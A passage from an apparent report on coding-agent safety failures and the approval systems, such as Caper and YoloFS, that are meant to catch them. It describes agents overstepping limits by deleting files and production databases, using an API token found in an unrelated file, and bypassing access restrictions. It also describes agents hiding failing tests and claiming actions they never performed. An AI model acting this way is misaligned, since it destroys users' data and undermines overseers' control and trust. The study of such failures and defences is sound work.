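These are shares of all runs. When the agents acted, they overstepped 55.8–67.8% of the time. In most of the remaining runs, they stopped without asking, for instance after describing a plan.

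Vague targets reduced safety the most. When the request used a phrase that fitted several objects instead of naming a unique one, the share of actions that were safe fell from 67.9% to 8.6%. The agents acted only a little less often, in 59.5% of runs instead of 70.9%. They acted about as often whatever the size of the possible harm, in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared ones.

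Ji and colleagues did not score whether agents inspected the system before acting. In the logs, agents picked a plausible object from what they could see nearby. Inspection would not always have been enough. An agent that finds three old branches may still not know which one the user meant, and then it has to ask.

The harness affects how often an agent asks the user a question. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex and 10.5% in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier.

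The table shows that these agents often guessed when they could have found out by asking. It doesn't predict how often agents cause accidents at work, because the models were fairly small, most prompts were deliberately vague, and nobody had to confirm the commands. Destructive commands have, however, caused accidents in production systems.

### Adding more signals

Checks that run before deployment can give the agent an error message about an effect it would otherwise never see. A scanner can report that a configuration would create a public storage bucket, and a company can write its own policy rules that stop the deployment until somebody approves an exception.

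*IaC-Guard-V* (Chauhan, 2026) tested three models on repairing 50 faulty Terraform files. After each repair, the Checkov scanner checked whether the original warning was gone and whether new ones had appeared. The model saw the results and could try twice more. In one case, Checkov warned about an unencrypted disk, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 removed the server's public address instead. Checkov still reported the disk, and the model encrypted it on the next attempt.

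The models repaired 44–50% of the files when given one attempt and a general request to fix the security problem, and 68–92% when given the scanner's feedback. For faults that exposed something to the public, successful repairs rose from 3 of 18 to 17 of 18.

Some of this gain came from having three attempts, and some from being told which rule the file had broken, information the general request did not include. But in the feedback condition, Claude Opus 4.6 already had the rule at its first attempt and repaired only 17 files. After receiving the scanner's results, it repaired 28 of the other 33 on its second attempt. Retrying alone seems unlikely to have repaired so many of the files it had just failed to fix.

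The same scanner guided the repairs and scored them, so the experiment has the same limit as the deployment loop. It shows that models can satisfy Checkov when they see its output. Vargas and colleagues used two scanners, Trivy and Checkov. After one round of feedback from both, the share of GPT-5.4's files that passed Trivy rose from 17.7% to 61.4%, while the share that passed Checkov rose from 0.5% to 2.8%. The sets of files before and after feedback differed slightly, but that cannot explain so large a difference between the scanners.

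A repair may also satisfy a rule without fixing the underlying fault. In *TerraProbe*, Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas (2026) report that 10 of the 14 repairs to real-world files that they examined by hand did this. Nine of those ten involve a single Checkov rule, which they describe as detecting overly broad permissions. Vargas and colleagues list the same rule as a check for network logging, so this result is doubtful. The simpler figures in *TerraProbe* are more useful. Of 96 repairs by a small Gemini model, 83.3% removed the targeted warning, but only 10.4% left a file with no warnings at all. The prompt had asked the model to fix one fault and leave the rest alone, so a company that checks only for that warning could easily deploy a file with several others.

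Much of the benefit does not require feedback. When Vargas and colleagues' prompt did not mention security, 4 of the valid files Claude Opus wrote passed the Trivy scanner. When the prompt listed the scanners' rules and the required settings, 124 of 134 passed. As with the robot arm, advice that applies to every attempt can go in the first prompt, and the scanner can then catch what the model still gets wrong.

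Scanners cannot test how a system behaves in use. To test this, engineers often use a *staged rollout*, in which they apply a change to a small share of servers or users, watch for errors, and extend it if all goes well. Chauhan, Vargas, Alsaid and their colleagues never put their configurations into service, so their results can't be used to estimate how many faults a staged rollout would catch. It should work well for a server that runs out of memory, because the failure is visible and affects few people. It would do little to protect the customer reports, because a public bucket causes no errors and is open to everyone from the first minute.

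## Deleted files and databases: Gemini CLI, PocketOS and later incidents

Several agents have destroyed files or databases during jobs that did not call for deleting anything. A deletion takes effect in seconds, whereas a faulty cloud template can go unnoticed for months. Most public accounts come from the person who lost the data.

### A folder that did not exist

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager trying out programming with AI, asked Gemini CLI to move the files from some earlier coding experiments into a new folder. Gemini CLI is Google's command-line coding agent. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) retells what happened, following Gupta's own analysis. The agent decided to create the new folder and then move the files into it. With invented names, and in simplified form, the commands were:

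```
mkdir "new"
move app.py "new"
move notes.txt "new"
move data.csv "new"
```

For some reason `mkdir` did not create the folder. The Windows command `move` puts a file in the destination folder if that folder exists, but renames the file if nothing of that name exists. So the first `move` renamed `app.py` to `new`. The second gave `notes.txt` the same name and overwrote what had been `app.py`. Each further `move` overwrote the previous file, so only the last one survived.

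Windows prints "1 file(s) moved" whether `move` puts a file into a folder or renames it, so the agent could not have told from that output which had happened.

Listing the folder right after `mkdir`, which Gupta calls a read-after-write check, would have stopped the whole sequence. The last chance to check before losing a file was after the first `move`, when the only damage was a wrong file name, because the second `move` left one file gone.

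Rereading the commands could have shown that every `move` depended on `mkdir` having worked, but it would not have revealed the missing folder, since the commands are correct if the folder exists. The agent could then have joined the commands with `&&`, which runs the next command only if the previous one reports success, but it isn't clear that `mkdir` reported its failure. The agent later wrote that the command had "likely failed silently", although Windows normally prints an error. The agent may have ignored an error in its prompt, or the harness may not have passed the error on. In a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage, one user of coding agents describes other sessions in which agents did not know a command had failed, or output was cut so short that it was useless. Listing the folder would have shown that it was missing in any of these cases.

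The account comes from a single user, Gupta, who uploaded the session log himself. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* calls the log a "purported" record. Google did not answer Mashable's request for comment, according to Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*. Gupta's explanation fits the fact that exactly one file survived, but nobody has confirmed it independently.

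### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and customers. In April 2026 it stored its data with Railway, a cloud provider. Its founder, Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how an agent deleted the production database that the company's customers relied on. The agent was the one built into the code editor Cursor, and it was running Claude Opus 4.6.

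On Friday 24 April the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It encountered a login credential that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a *volume*, Railway's term for a storage disk. This required an API token, a string of characters that identifies a program to the provider and gives it permissions. The agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent then sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request with the ID of the volume, which held the production database. Nine seconds later the database was gone, apparently along with its backups.

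The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. The next morning, rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from card payments, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

PocketOS got all its data back, according to Abdelwahab's post for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. Crane published his post before the recovery, so it describes the outage as a permanent loss.

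The agent made two separate mistakes. First, it deleted a volume without being asked to, using a token it had not been given for that purpose. Self-critique could have caught this error of inference, because the instructions and the origin of the token were both in the agent's session. Second, it did not establish which environment the volume belonged to. Rereading the request could not have settled this, because the ID in it is a string of letters and digits that doesn't identify the environment. Looking up the volume at Railway presumably would have settled it.

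If the agent had deleted the same volume through Railway's website, PocketOS could have undone the deletion within 48 hours. Deletions through the API, the interface for programs, took effect at once. Another customer had already lost a volume this way on 13 April, and a Railway employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that such deletions were immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS incident, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same 48-hour delay for the API. Railway could therefore make `volumeDelete` reversible without changing the agent or the model.

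Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane writes that every token had full power over everything. According to Abdelwahab, customers could restrict a token to one workspace, project or environment, but the website did not make the choice obvious, and PocketOS had a token with access to the whole account. A token restricted to staging would have prevented the deletion, but Crane needed this one to manage domains, presumably including those of the live system. The restrictions Abdelwahab lists limit where a token works rather than which operations it allows. Crane's complaint seems justified on this point, because a token restricted to production might still have been able to delete the production volume.

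Better permissions also help only if the agent has to follow them. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's built-in agent holds every destructive operation for the user to review. But johanstivenrengifo reports in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent* that the agent deleted the database and a disk with about 400 MB of backups after being asked to analyse a connection error. The post does not mention a review, and it is only one customer's account.

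### Commands that reach further than their text

In July 2026 a developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to the live database of a personal website. The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing the structure of databases, to run `prisma migrate diff`, a command whose name suggests a harmless comparison. For some comparisons, Prisma empties a scratch copy called the shadow database, then replays all past changes in it. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database as the shadow database.

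*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) describes a database reset that affected all 22 tables. Prisma then rebuilt the database from an outdated list of changes, and two tables missing from that list disappeared entirely. The agent noticed within minutes, stopped and told the developer. Much of the content was recovered from backups and other sources.

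The word "diff" does not suggest that the command can delete data, but anyone who knows how Prisma works would recognize the danger from the option's name, `--shadow-database-url`, because Prisma empties shadow databases. If the model had learned this and could see that the address led to live data, it had enough information to avoid the mistake. If it had not learned this, it could have found it in the manual.

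Reading the text of a command would have helped less in the September 2026 incident, when an agent deleted 48,000 files. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes an agent that had to rebuild a test environment while repairing software for analysing stock-options data. The agent treated Windows *junctions*, which are links that make a folder stored elsewhere appear inside the current one, as ordinary folders and followed them into the live project. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* identifies the agent as Claude Code and reports that it deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. It also damaged the project's Git repository, so the file history was lost.

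Deleting a test folder takes the same command whether or not the folder contains junctions, which are links to other folders. The command `dir /AL` lists junctions, so an agent that ran it before deleting the folder could have removed the links without following them.

Other users have reported deletions that spread similarly. In *[Windows] Agent Shell*, a Cursor user describes a command meant to remove one temporary folder. The drive's log recorded about 210,000 deletions in 40 seconds. The user blames a backslash just before a quotation mark, which can stop Windows from recognising where the folder's name ends. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user reports losing about 240 GB from a second drive, to which they had redirected Downloads and other personal folders.

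The incidents differ in what the agent failed to find out, and in how good the evidence is.

| Incident | Type of failure | Check that could have prevented it | Basis of the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Feedback missing or unread | List the new folder | One user, with an uploaded log |
| PocketOS | Assumption never checked | Look up the volume's environment | The customer and the provider |
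| Prisma | Assumption never checked, behind a harmless command name | Create an empty database to serve as the shadow | One Reddit post |
| Junctions | Reach not visible in the command | List the links in the folder | One Reddit post, since deleted |
| Cursor's temporary folder | Reach not visible to most readers | Print the path as Windows reads it | One user, quoting a drive log |

PocketOS is the best-established of the five cases. It is the only one with accounts from two sides, and although their interests conflict, they agree on the request the agent sent and the token it used. News articles add little evidence for the other cases because they retell the same posts.

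### Output that comes too late

A command can produce plenty of feedback while it runs without giving the agent a chance to react. Docker, which sells software for isolating programs, describes an October 2025 report by the developer Mike Wolak that Claude Code had run `rm -rf` from the root of a Linux system. The log showed thousands of "Permission denied" messages as the command tried to delete system folders. Any one of these messages would have revealed the mistake, but in the usual agent loop the harness passes on the output only after the command finishes.

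Closer monitoring would only have limited the damage. In the junction incident the agent deleted about 470 files per second, so a harness that stopped the command after two seconds would still have lost over 900 files. The PocketOS deletion was a single request and could not be stopped partway. For actions like these, the information has to be available before the command runs, or the system has to keep a copy of the deleted data for a while, as Railway now does. The harness can also run a command in isolation and let someone inspect its effects before making them permanent.

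An effect can also become irreversible slowly. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small dataset. The agent chose a database costing $375 a month for 35 MB of data. The developer found out six months later from a bill of $2,400, for something that should have cost about $30. The agent could have looked up the price before it started, but it could not have learned of the cost from its own output because the session had ended long before the bill arrived.

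People can also give up on data too early. In July 2025 an agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's production database. According to flyingpenguin's *AI Coding Tools Are Destroying Data and Drives Without Warning*, the platform said it could not restore the data, but the customer got it back. A wrong claim that files deleted from a local disk are unrecoverable can become true, because new files may overwrite the space the old ones occupied. Docker reports that on one developer's Mac, the drive had already cleared that space when the recovery attempt began. After an accident, the agent should therefore stop writing to the disk, and people should give little weight to its judgment about whether the data is lost.

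### What a confession is evidence of

Several of these agents apologized dramatically. Gemini CLI wrote "I have failed you completely and catastrophically". According to the forum thread *CRITICAL BUG*, another Google tool, Antigravity, began its explanation with "My God…" after wiping a user's drive. The PocketOS agent listed the safety rules it had broken, which Crane presents as the agent "on the record, in writing".

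An agent's confession is text that the model generates after the event from the conversation so far and the user's question, not from a stored record of its reasons. Asking an agent why it destroyed the data implies that it did something wrong, which makes an apology with a list of faults a likely response.

The confession can still contain true statements, because the model can read the commands and outputs in its prompt. One Hacker News participant argued that asking for explanations makes sense because the history is often very long, the model reads it faster than a person, and some tools do not show the user all of it. Another proposed a test in which the user writes a false history of the model doing something odd, then asks for the reason. In that participant's experience, the model invents a reason for an act it never performed. If so, a fluent explanation is not evidence that the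 model has access to what caused its behaviour.

It makes sense to assess each claim in an agent's confession separately. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had not read Railway's documentation, which anyone with the session log can check. It also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This second claim is about what led to the deletion, and a confession written afterward cannot establish it. Any reasoning the model wrote before sending the request would be better evidence, though not conclusive.

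Gemini's confession seems to have been wrong about what happened to the files. Gemini said the `move` commands had sent them to an unknown location. If Gupta's reconstruction is right, there was no such location, because each file had overwritten the previous one. Someone who believed the confession would have searched the disk for a folder instead of trying to recover overwritten files.

Researchers sometimes rely on such statements too. Al Hasan and Biswas attribute 122 incidents to "reward exploitation", in which the agent pursued a superficial sign of success, such as the absence of error messages. They illustrate this with an agent that commented out failing code and later wrote that it had been "taking shortcuts". The commented-out code is good evidence that the agent hid the errors instead of fixing them, and the admission adds almost nothing to that evidence.

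### Counting incidents

Al Hasan and Biswas began with 16,586 issues, the public reports that users file on GitHub, from the repositories of 13 AI models and coding tools. Three language models narrowed these to 789 candidates, and human annotators confirmed 547 as genuine safety failures in ordinary use, with no attacker involved. Combining them with 185 research papers, they sorted the failures into 33 types. These were the five most common in the reports:

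| Type | Incidents | Share of 547 |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit instruction or constraint | 221 | 40.4% |
| Destructive operation | 134 | 24.5% |
| Bypassing an access restriction | 100 | 18.3% |
| Losing track of earlier context | 89 | 16.3% |
| Claiming an action without evidence of having done it | 86 | 15.7% |

One incident can belong to several types. PocketOS would probably fall under the first three. The annotators rated 326 incidents high or critical in severity, and 170 involved data loss. None of the 185 papers covered destructive operations, which suggests researchers had rarely studied them before people began losing files.

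Their findings about causes are less certain because public reports seldom include a full record of the session, so the annotators mostly had to infer the cause from the outcome. The most common cause, in 244 incidents, was that the agent gave an instruction too little priority. In a sample of 15 incidents, Al Hasan and Biswas traced nine to the model and six to the harness. They also excluded six agent frameworks because most reports about them concerned the tools, which probably biases the collection towards model failures.

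A collection like this can't show how often agents destroy data. Let N be the number of tasks agents carry out, p the chance that a task ends in a destructive failure, and q the chance that such a failure reaches the collection. The expected number of incidents in it is

n = Npq.

The study found 134 failures (n). If agents did ten million tasks and one failure in ten reached the collection, the failure rate p would be about 0.013%. If they did one million tasks and one failure in a hundred reached it, p would be about 1.3%, a hundred times as high. Both pairs of assumptions are invented, and nothing in the study shows which is closer to the truth.

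The same problem affects comparisons. Bug fixing and setup together account for over 65% of the incidents, but they may also be what people use agents for most. The number of labels the annotators assigned rose from 47 for June 2025 to 100 for July, which could reflect more failures, more users or a greater willingness to complain. The value of q also differs by type of failure, because users will report an emptied drive but not a deleted file they never miss.

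Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that they cannot estimate the risk per task, yet they write that the risk of catastrophic failure "scales directly" with an agent's autonomy. This is true in that an agent without write access cannot delete files. Beyond that, their data shows only that reports about bug fixing and setup tended to be more severe than reports about documentation or optimisation.

Incident collections can also preserve an early version of events. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) has an AI-generated summary that lists "significant data loss" and does not mention the recovery. A researcher who used such entries to count permanent losses would wrongly include PocketOS.

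These records are most useful for showing what can go wrong. One well-documented case is enough to show that `volumeDelete` needed a delay, or that an agent should check for junctions before it deletes a folder. A company's own logs are a better source for estimating how often these incidents happen, because the company knows how many tasks its agents carried out and can search for deletions that nobody reported.

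## Approving a command after seeing what it did

Many harnesses ask someone to approve a command before it runs, and a careful approver might have prevented some of the deletions described above. But an approver who sees only the text of a command is in the same position as the agent. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, illustrate this with an agent that has to remove a project's build files and compile the project again. It proposes

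`make clean && make`

`make clean` runs the instructions named `clean` in a project file called the Makefile. In one workspace, they delete only `build/`, a folder that the second command recreates. In another, they delete `src/`, which contains the source code, and `.git/`, which contains the project's history. The request and the command are identical in both, so an approver who sees nothing else cannot tell the workspaces apart and risks either destroying the code or blocking a routine job.

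Wu and colleagues run the command in isolation and have the approver judge its effects. Reading the Makefile would be enough in this case, but a Makefile can call scripts that call other programs, and the approver would then have to work out what all of them do on this machine.

### Approvers who see only the text

Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports 97%. Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so these rates do not prove that users are careless.

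The later post reports better evidence from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work in a practice environment. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and the testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. People may be more careful with their own files than with practice code. The experiment also measured attention, since the danger was visible in the command's text. Even a fully attentive reader would have seen no danger in the text of `make clean`.

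Auto mode replaces most of these prompts with a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks each command. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same experiment. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the output of earlier commands. Anthropic removes the output mainly because an attacker can plant instructions in it.

Anthropic also tested the classifier on real sessions, where it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls and missed 17% of 52 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

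Seeing the effects would probably not have prevented most of these misses. In most of those Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

Other failures do come from not seeing a command's effects. Among the 290 reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues collected, 52 involved a filter that checked a command's text but missed its effect, and 31 involved an approval prompt that gave the user too little information. Anthropic has since given its classifier some information about the workspace. The classifier now receives the output of `git status` before a Git command that could discard unsaved work. This helps with one family of commands with well-known risks, but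 it would not show what a project's own `clean` instructions delete.

### Undoing a command

If a command's effects are reversible, someone can judge them after it has run. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, proposed this for language models that act on files, databases and online services. They argued that people can often check a result more easily than the code that produced it.

The GoEx system can undo an action in two ways. The model can write a second command that reverses the first, and GoEx can test this second command in an isolated container. This works for creating a folder, but no command can reverse a deletion unless a copy of the data still exists. The other way is to save the earlier state, for example with Git, or to leave a database transaction open until the user accepts the changes. This is more reliable because nobody has to know in advance what the command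 will change. Neither way can undo a sent email, so for such actions GoEx limits which accounts the model can use.

YoloFS, a file system that Zhong and colleagues built for coding agents, covers every file an agent can reach. It keeps all of the agent's changes in a separate store until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent sees a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted, and it can go back to an earlier state. An agent that has read a password still has it after the changes are undone, so YoloFS can also ask the user before the agent opens a sensitive file.

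Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command had a destructive side effect. Claude Code with YoloFS noticed the damage and undid it in eight of them. In one of the other three, a deployment script deleted the source folder, and the agent noticed the deletion but took it for a normal part of deployment. The changes were still in the separate store, so a user could have rejected them. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of the 11.

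On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed user input 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, with nearly the same success rate. Users had fewer decisions to make and more information for the final one, but the agent still judged its own commands before the user did.

### How Caper works

Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, gives that judgment to a separate model. The agent works in a container, an isolated environment with its own files, and Caper handles each shell command in five steps:

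1. It takes a snapshot of the container.
2. It runs the command in the container with network access switched off, and holds back the output. A tracing program records which files the command reads or changes, which programs it starts and which connections it attempts.
3. It condenses this record into an effects report of at most 8 kilobytes. The report lists lasting file changes, attempted connections, output, and any reading of protected files such as stored passwords. For small text files, it includes the text that changed.
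4. A language model, the approver, receives the report along with the user's request, the conversation so far and the command. It decides whether the effects fall within the task.
5. If the approver allows the command, Caper keeps the changed container and gives the agent the output. If the approver blocks it, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

With `make clean`, the report would list the deletion of `src/` and `.git/` in one workspace and only of `build/` in the other.

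An allowed command runs only once, so the file changes that Caper keeps are the ones the approver saw. If the harness instead tried the command on a copy and then ran it again on the original files, the second run could turn out differently.

In one test, a user asked for a database migration, a change to how a database is organised, using the command `make migrate`, which also deleted three tables. Claude Code's auto mode allowed the command. Caper's report showed that the database file had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the approver blocked the command because data might have been lost without a backup. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact. The approver still had to interpret the drop in size, since a database file can also shrink when a program removes unused space from it.

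Caper adds about half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one, plus a median of 3.2 seconds for the approver's decision. Model use costs about 1.9 cents per task, compared with 0.6 cents when the agent runs without approval.

### Caper against six other systems

Wu and colleagues used two benchmarks. The first, SABER, has 682 tasks that use only the shell, each a software request that could lead to a specific harm, such as leaking a password or deleting data. Wu and colleagues built the second, YoloFS-Ext, by extending Zhong and colleagues' tasks. In its 102 dangerous tasks, the user asks the agent to run a tool that does the requested job but also deletes or overwrites a file the request doesn't mention. Each dangerous task has a harmless version with the same request and command, in which the tool does only the requested job.

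Caper had six competitors. CARE applies fixed rules to a command's text and asks a model about unclear cases. TS-Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard are language models trained to judge safety from text. The other two were Claude Code's auto mode and YoloFS. Every system in the table controlled the same agent model, GLM-5.3-Flash.

| System | SABER tasks ending in harm | Dangerous YoloFS-Ext tasks ending in harm | Harmful command blocked | Same command blocked in harmless twin |
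|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – | – |
| CARE | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard | 18.8% | 94.1% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 18.6% | 62.7% | 14.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 16.0% | 67.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | – | – |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 62.7% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 84.3% | 1.0% |

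The last two columns fit the argument about indistinguishable states. All five systems that judge text blocked the command almost exactly as often in the harmless twins as in the dangerous tasks. Making them stricter would have blocked it more often in both. Caper blocked the command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and in only one of the 102 twins.

YoloFS-Ext is the most favorable test for observation because Wu and colleagues designed it so that neither the request nor the command shows any sign of the danger. The advantage on SABER is smaller but still substantial. Wu and colleagues corrected SABER's scoring program after finding that it counted some harmless actions as harmful. With the original program, Caper's rate is 9.0%, and the other six systems' rates range from 16.0% to 23.4%.

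The systems also used different models as judges, so some of Caper's lead over CARE and the three safety models may come from a better judge. The comparison inside Claude Code avoids this problem because auto mode and Caper used the same agent and approver model. On SABER, 10.0% of tasks ended in harm with Caper and 14.8% with auto mode. On the dangerous YoloFS-Ext tasks, the rates were 6.9% with Caper and 62.7% with auto mode.

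TS-Guard did worse than no approver on YoloFS-Ext. It blocked 39% of all commands but rarely the harmful one. It may have done worse because it blocked commands the agent would have used to inspect the tool first.

Caper's extra safety came with a drop in safely completed SABER tasks, from 57.4% without approval to 48.6% with Caper. Wu and colleagues emphasise that the overall share of safe outcomes held steady, but this share includes tasks that the agent declined or paused. The 1.0% rate of false blocks covers only the command that runs the tool. Caper blocked only other commands in about 20 of the 204 YoloFS-Ext tasks, and Wu and colleagues do not report how many of those blocks were justified.

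### Predicting the effects instead

Running every command in isolation takes some engineering, and a model could instead predict what the command will do. Wu and colleagues compared the two approaches on YoloFS-Ext. The model read the command and the files it referred to, following references up to three levels deep, and the approver received the model's prediction in place of the effects report.

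| What the approver saw | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Prediction made the agent safer. The difference in harm between prediction and observation was four tasks out of 102, which could be chance. But with prediction, the approver still refused most of the harmless commands, blocking 63 twins compared with one under observation.

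An approver that cares more about preventing damage than about avoiding delays will refuse whenever it has some doubt. Let p be the probability that a command is harmful, L the loss if the approver allows a harmful command, and C the cost of blocking a harmless one. Allowing the command has an expected cost of pL, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p)C. Blocking is therefore better when

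p > C / (L + C).

If the damage would be 20 times as bad as a needless block, the approver should block any command with more than a 1 in 21 chance of being harmful, or about 5%. An approver that is 90% sure a command is safe, based on a prediction, should therefore block it. If that confidence is accurate, it will block nine harmless commands for every harmful one. After a harmless command has run, a report of its effects can bring the estimated chance of harm close to zero by showing that only the expected files changed.

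The results fit this explanation. The predicting model could not read the tool's code in 24 of the twins, and the approver blocked all 24. It also blocked 39 of the other 78, so readable code often did not give it enough confidence. When it saw the observed effects, it blocked one of the 24 and none of the 78.

Blocking a harmless command does not necessarily ruin a task, because the agent learns the reason and can try another way. But harmless commands far outnumber harmful ones in ordinary work, and people would soon be tempted to switch off an approver that refused most harmless commands.

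The amount of detail in the report also matters. When Wu and colleagues removed the changed text, harm rose from 7.8% to 13.7%. The increase came entirely from tasks in which the tool overwrote a file. Without the text, the approver could see that a file had changed size but not that its contents were gone.

Using models to simulate the results of actions is an older idea. ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues published in 2024, uses a language model to simulate an agent's tools so that researchers can look for risky behaviour. Wu and colleagues point out that the simulated result is the model's prediction, and the real code may do something else. Simulation is a reasonable way to find out what an agent tends to attempt, but it cannot show what a particular Makefile will delete.

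Later models have been trained on the results of running code. *CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) introduced a model trained on more than 120 million Python functions, with a record of how each line changed the local variables. Its predictions of these variables exactly matched the real values over 96% of the time. Such predictions could help an agent catch errors of inference, since the code and its input determine the variables. But the training records left out global variables and external side effects, such as changes to files, which an approver most needs to know about.

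Predicting what a terminal will print is harder. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) tested models on this, using another model to score each prediction against the real output. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best terminal score, about 59 out of 100. Across all the environments tested, factual accuracy was the weakest of the five qualities scored. If a file had existed before the session, a prediction of its contents only had to be plausible, because the model had no way to determine them. So even a model with a perfect score might not be able to identify which of the two workspaces it was in.

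A simulator must also track changes that produce no output. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes `report.txt` and tries to read it many steps later. The paper's simulator keeps a separate record of such changes and treats anything missing from the record as unknown rather than absent. With the same distinction, an approver working from predictions could ask for the missing fact instead of refusing.

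### Showing the effects to the agent

YoloFS also reports observed effects, but in Wu and colleagues' comparison, 35.3% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm when the agent used it. The agent had to judge the changes itself after each command, and most of the harm occurred in runs where it did not try to undo any of them. It undid nothing in 36 of the 102 runs, and 33 of those ended in harm. Of the 66 runs in which it undid something, only three ended in harm.

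It also safely completed only 22.5% of the tasks, compared with 60.8% under Caper. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the explanation Caper gives after a block, which helps the agent find another way to do the job.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the judgment has to come from outside the agent and before the changes become permanent. An outside judge has an advantage, because an agent that has just chosen a command may be inclined to see the result as what it intended. But the two systems also used different models as judges. Under YoloFS, the agent model judged its own changes, while Caper's approver was GPT-5.6 Luna. When Wu and colleagues gave the effects Caper observed to a weaker approver, 33.3% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, about the same as with YoloFS. Much of Caper's advantage may therefore come from a more capable judge. A fairer test would have the same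 model judge the same report, once as the agent and once as a separate approver.

The comparison also leaves out part of YoloFS. Wu and colleagues scored the files as the agent left them, before the step where a user can review and reject the changes. The version they tested never blocked anything, but the real system can prompt the user before the agent opens a sensitive file. On SABER, YoloFS had a harm rate of 21.2%, against 19.7% without approval. Wu and colleagues explain the higher rate by noting that nobody can take back a leaked password, which is true, but a difference of 1.5 points could easily be chance.

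### Limits of a trial run

Restoring a snapshot brings back only the container's files, so it can't recall a message or reverse a change on another company's server. Caper therefore switches off the network during the trial, and the report shows only that the command tried to connect. For the request that deleted PocketOS's database, the report would have shown an attempt to contact Railway, but not which database the volume held. An approver could still have blocked the request as outside the task. Patil and colleagues propose that online services offer a "dry run", which previews the result of a request without carrying it out.

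Many ordinary jobs need the network, for example to download software packages. Wu and colleagues say that Caper could allow downloads from approved sources, because the downloaded data stays in the container and disappears if the approver blocks the command. Sending data out is harder to allow because it takes effect before the approver decides.

A trial also covers only one run. Suppose an agent writes a script that deletes log files more than 30 days old, and tests it in a new project. The script finds nothing to delete, so the report is empty. A month later, the script may delete logs that somebody needed. Caper's approver has instructions to consider what a command sets up for later, but to do that it has to predict the effects from the code, and its prediction may be wrong. If a person or a scheduler runs the script next time, Caper will not check it.

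A language model still makes the final decision after reading the report and the request, and its decision can vary from one run to the next, but Wu and colleagues ran each system only once per task. Caper's advantage also depended on the type of harm. On SABER's tasks about leaking information, 4.3% ended in harm with Caper and 18.5% with Claude Code's auto mode. On tasks about destroying data, the rates were 14.3% and 13.0%, a difference of about one task. Caper probably showed no advantage there because a command that destroys data often shows this in its text, so the approver mainly has to decide whether the user wanted it. Caper's approver can only allow or block the command, although its explanation may lead the agent to ask the user.

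## Reports on work the agent never checked

Caper's approver gets a list of effects after every command. Most people who use agents see much less. They often read only the agent's closing message, because reading the whole session would take up the time they hoped to save. Someone running a dozen agents at once depends on that message even more.

### One report for two outcomes

Suppose a user asks an agent to raise a website's upload limit from 10 to 50 megabytes. The agent writes the new limit into a settings file, gets no error and stops without trying an upload. On some servers, a second settings file overrides the first, so the old limit may still apply.

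| State of the server | What the agent saw | What it reported | Limit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other file sets the limit | File saved | "Done" | 50 MB |
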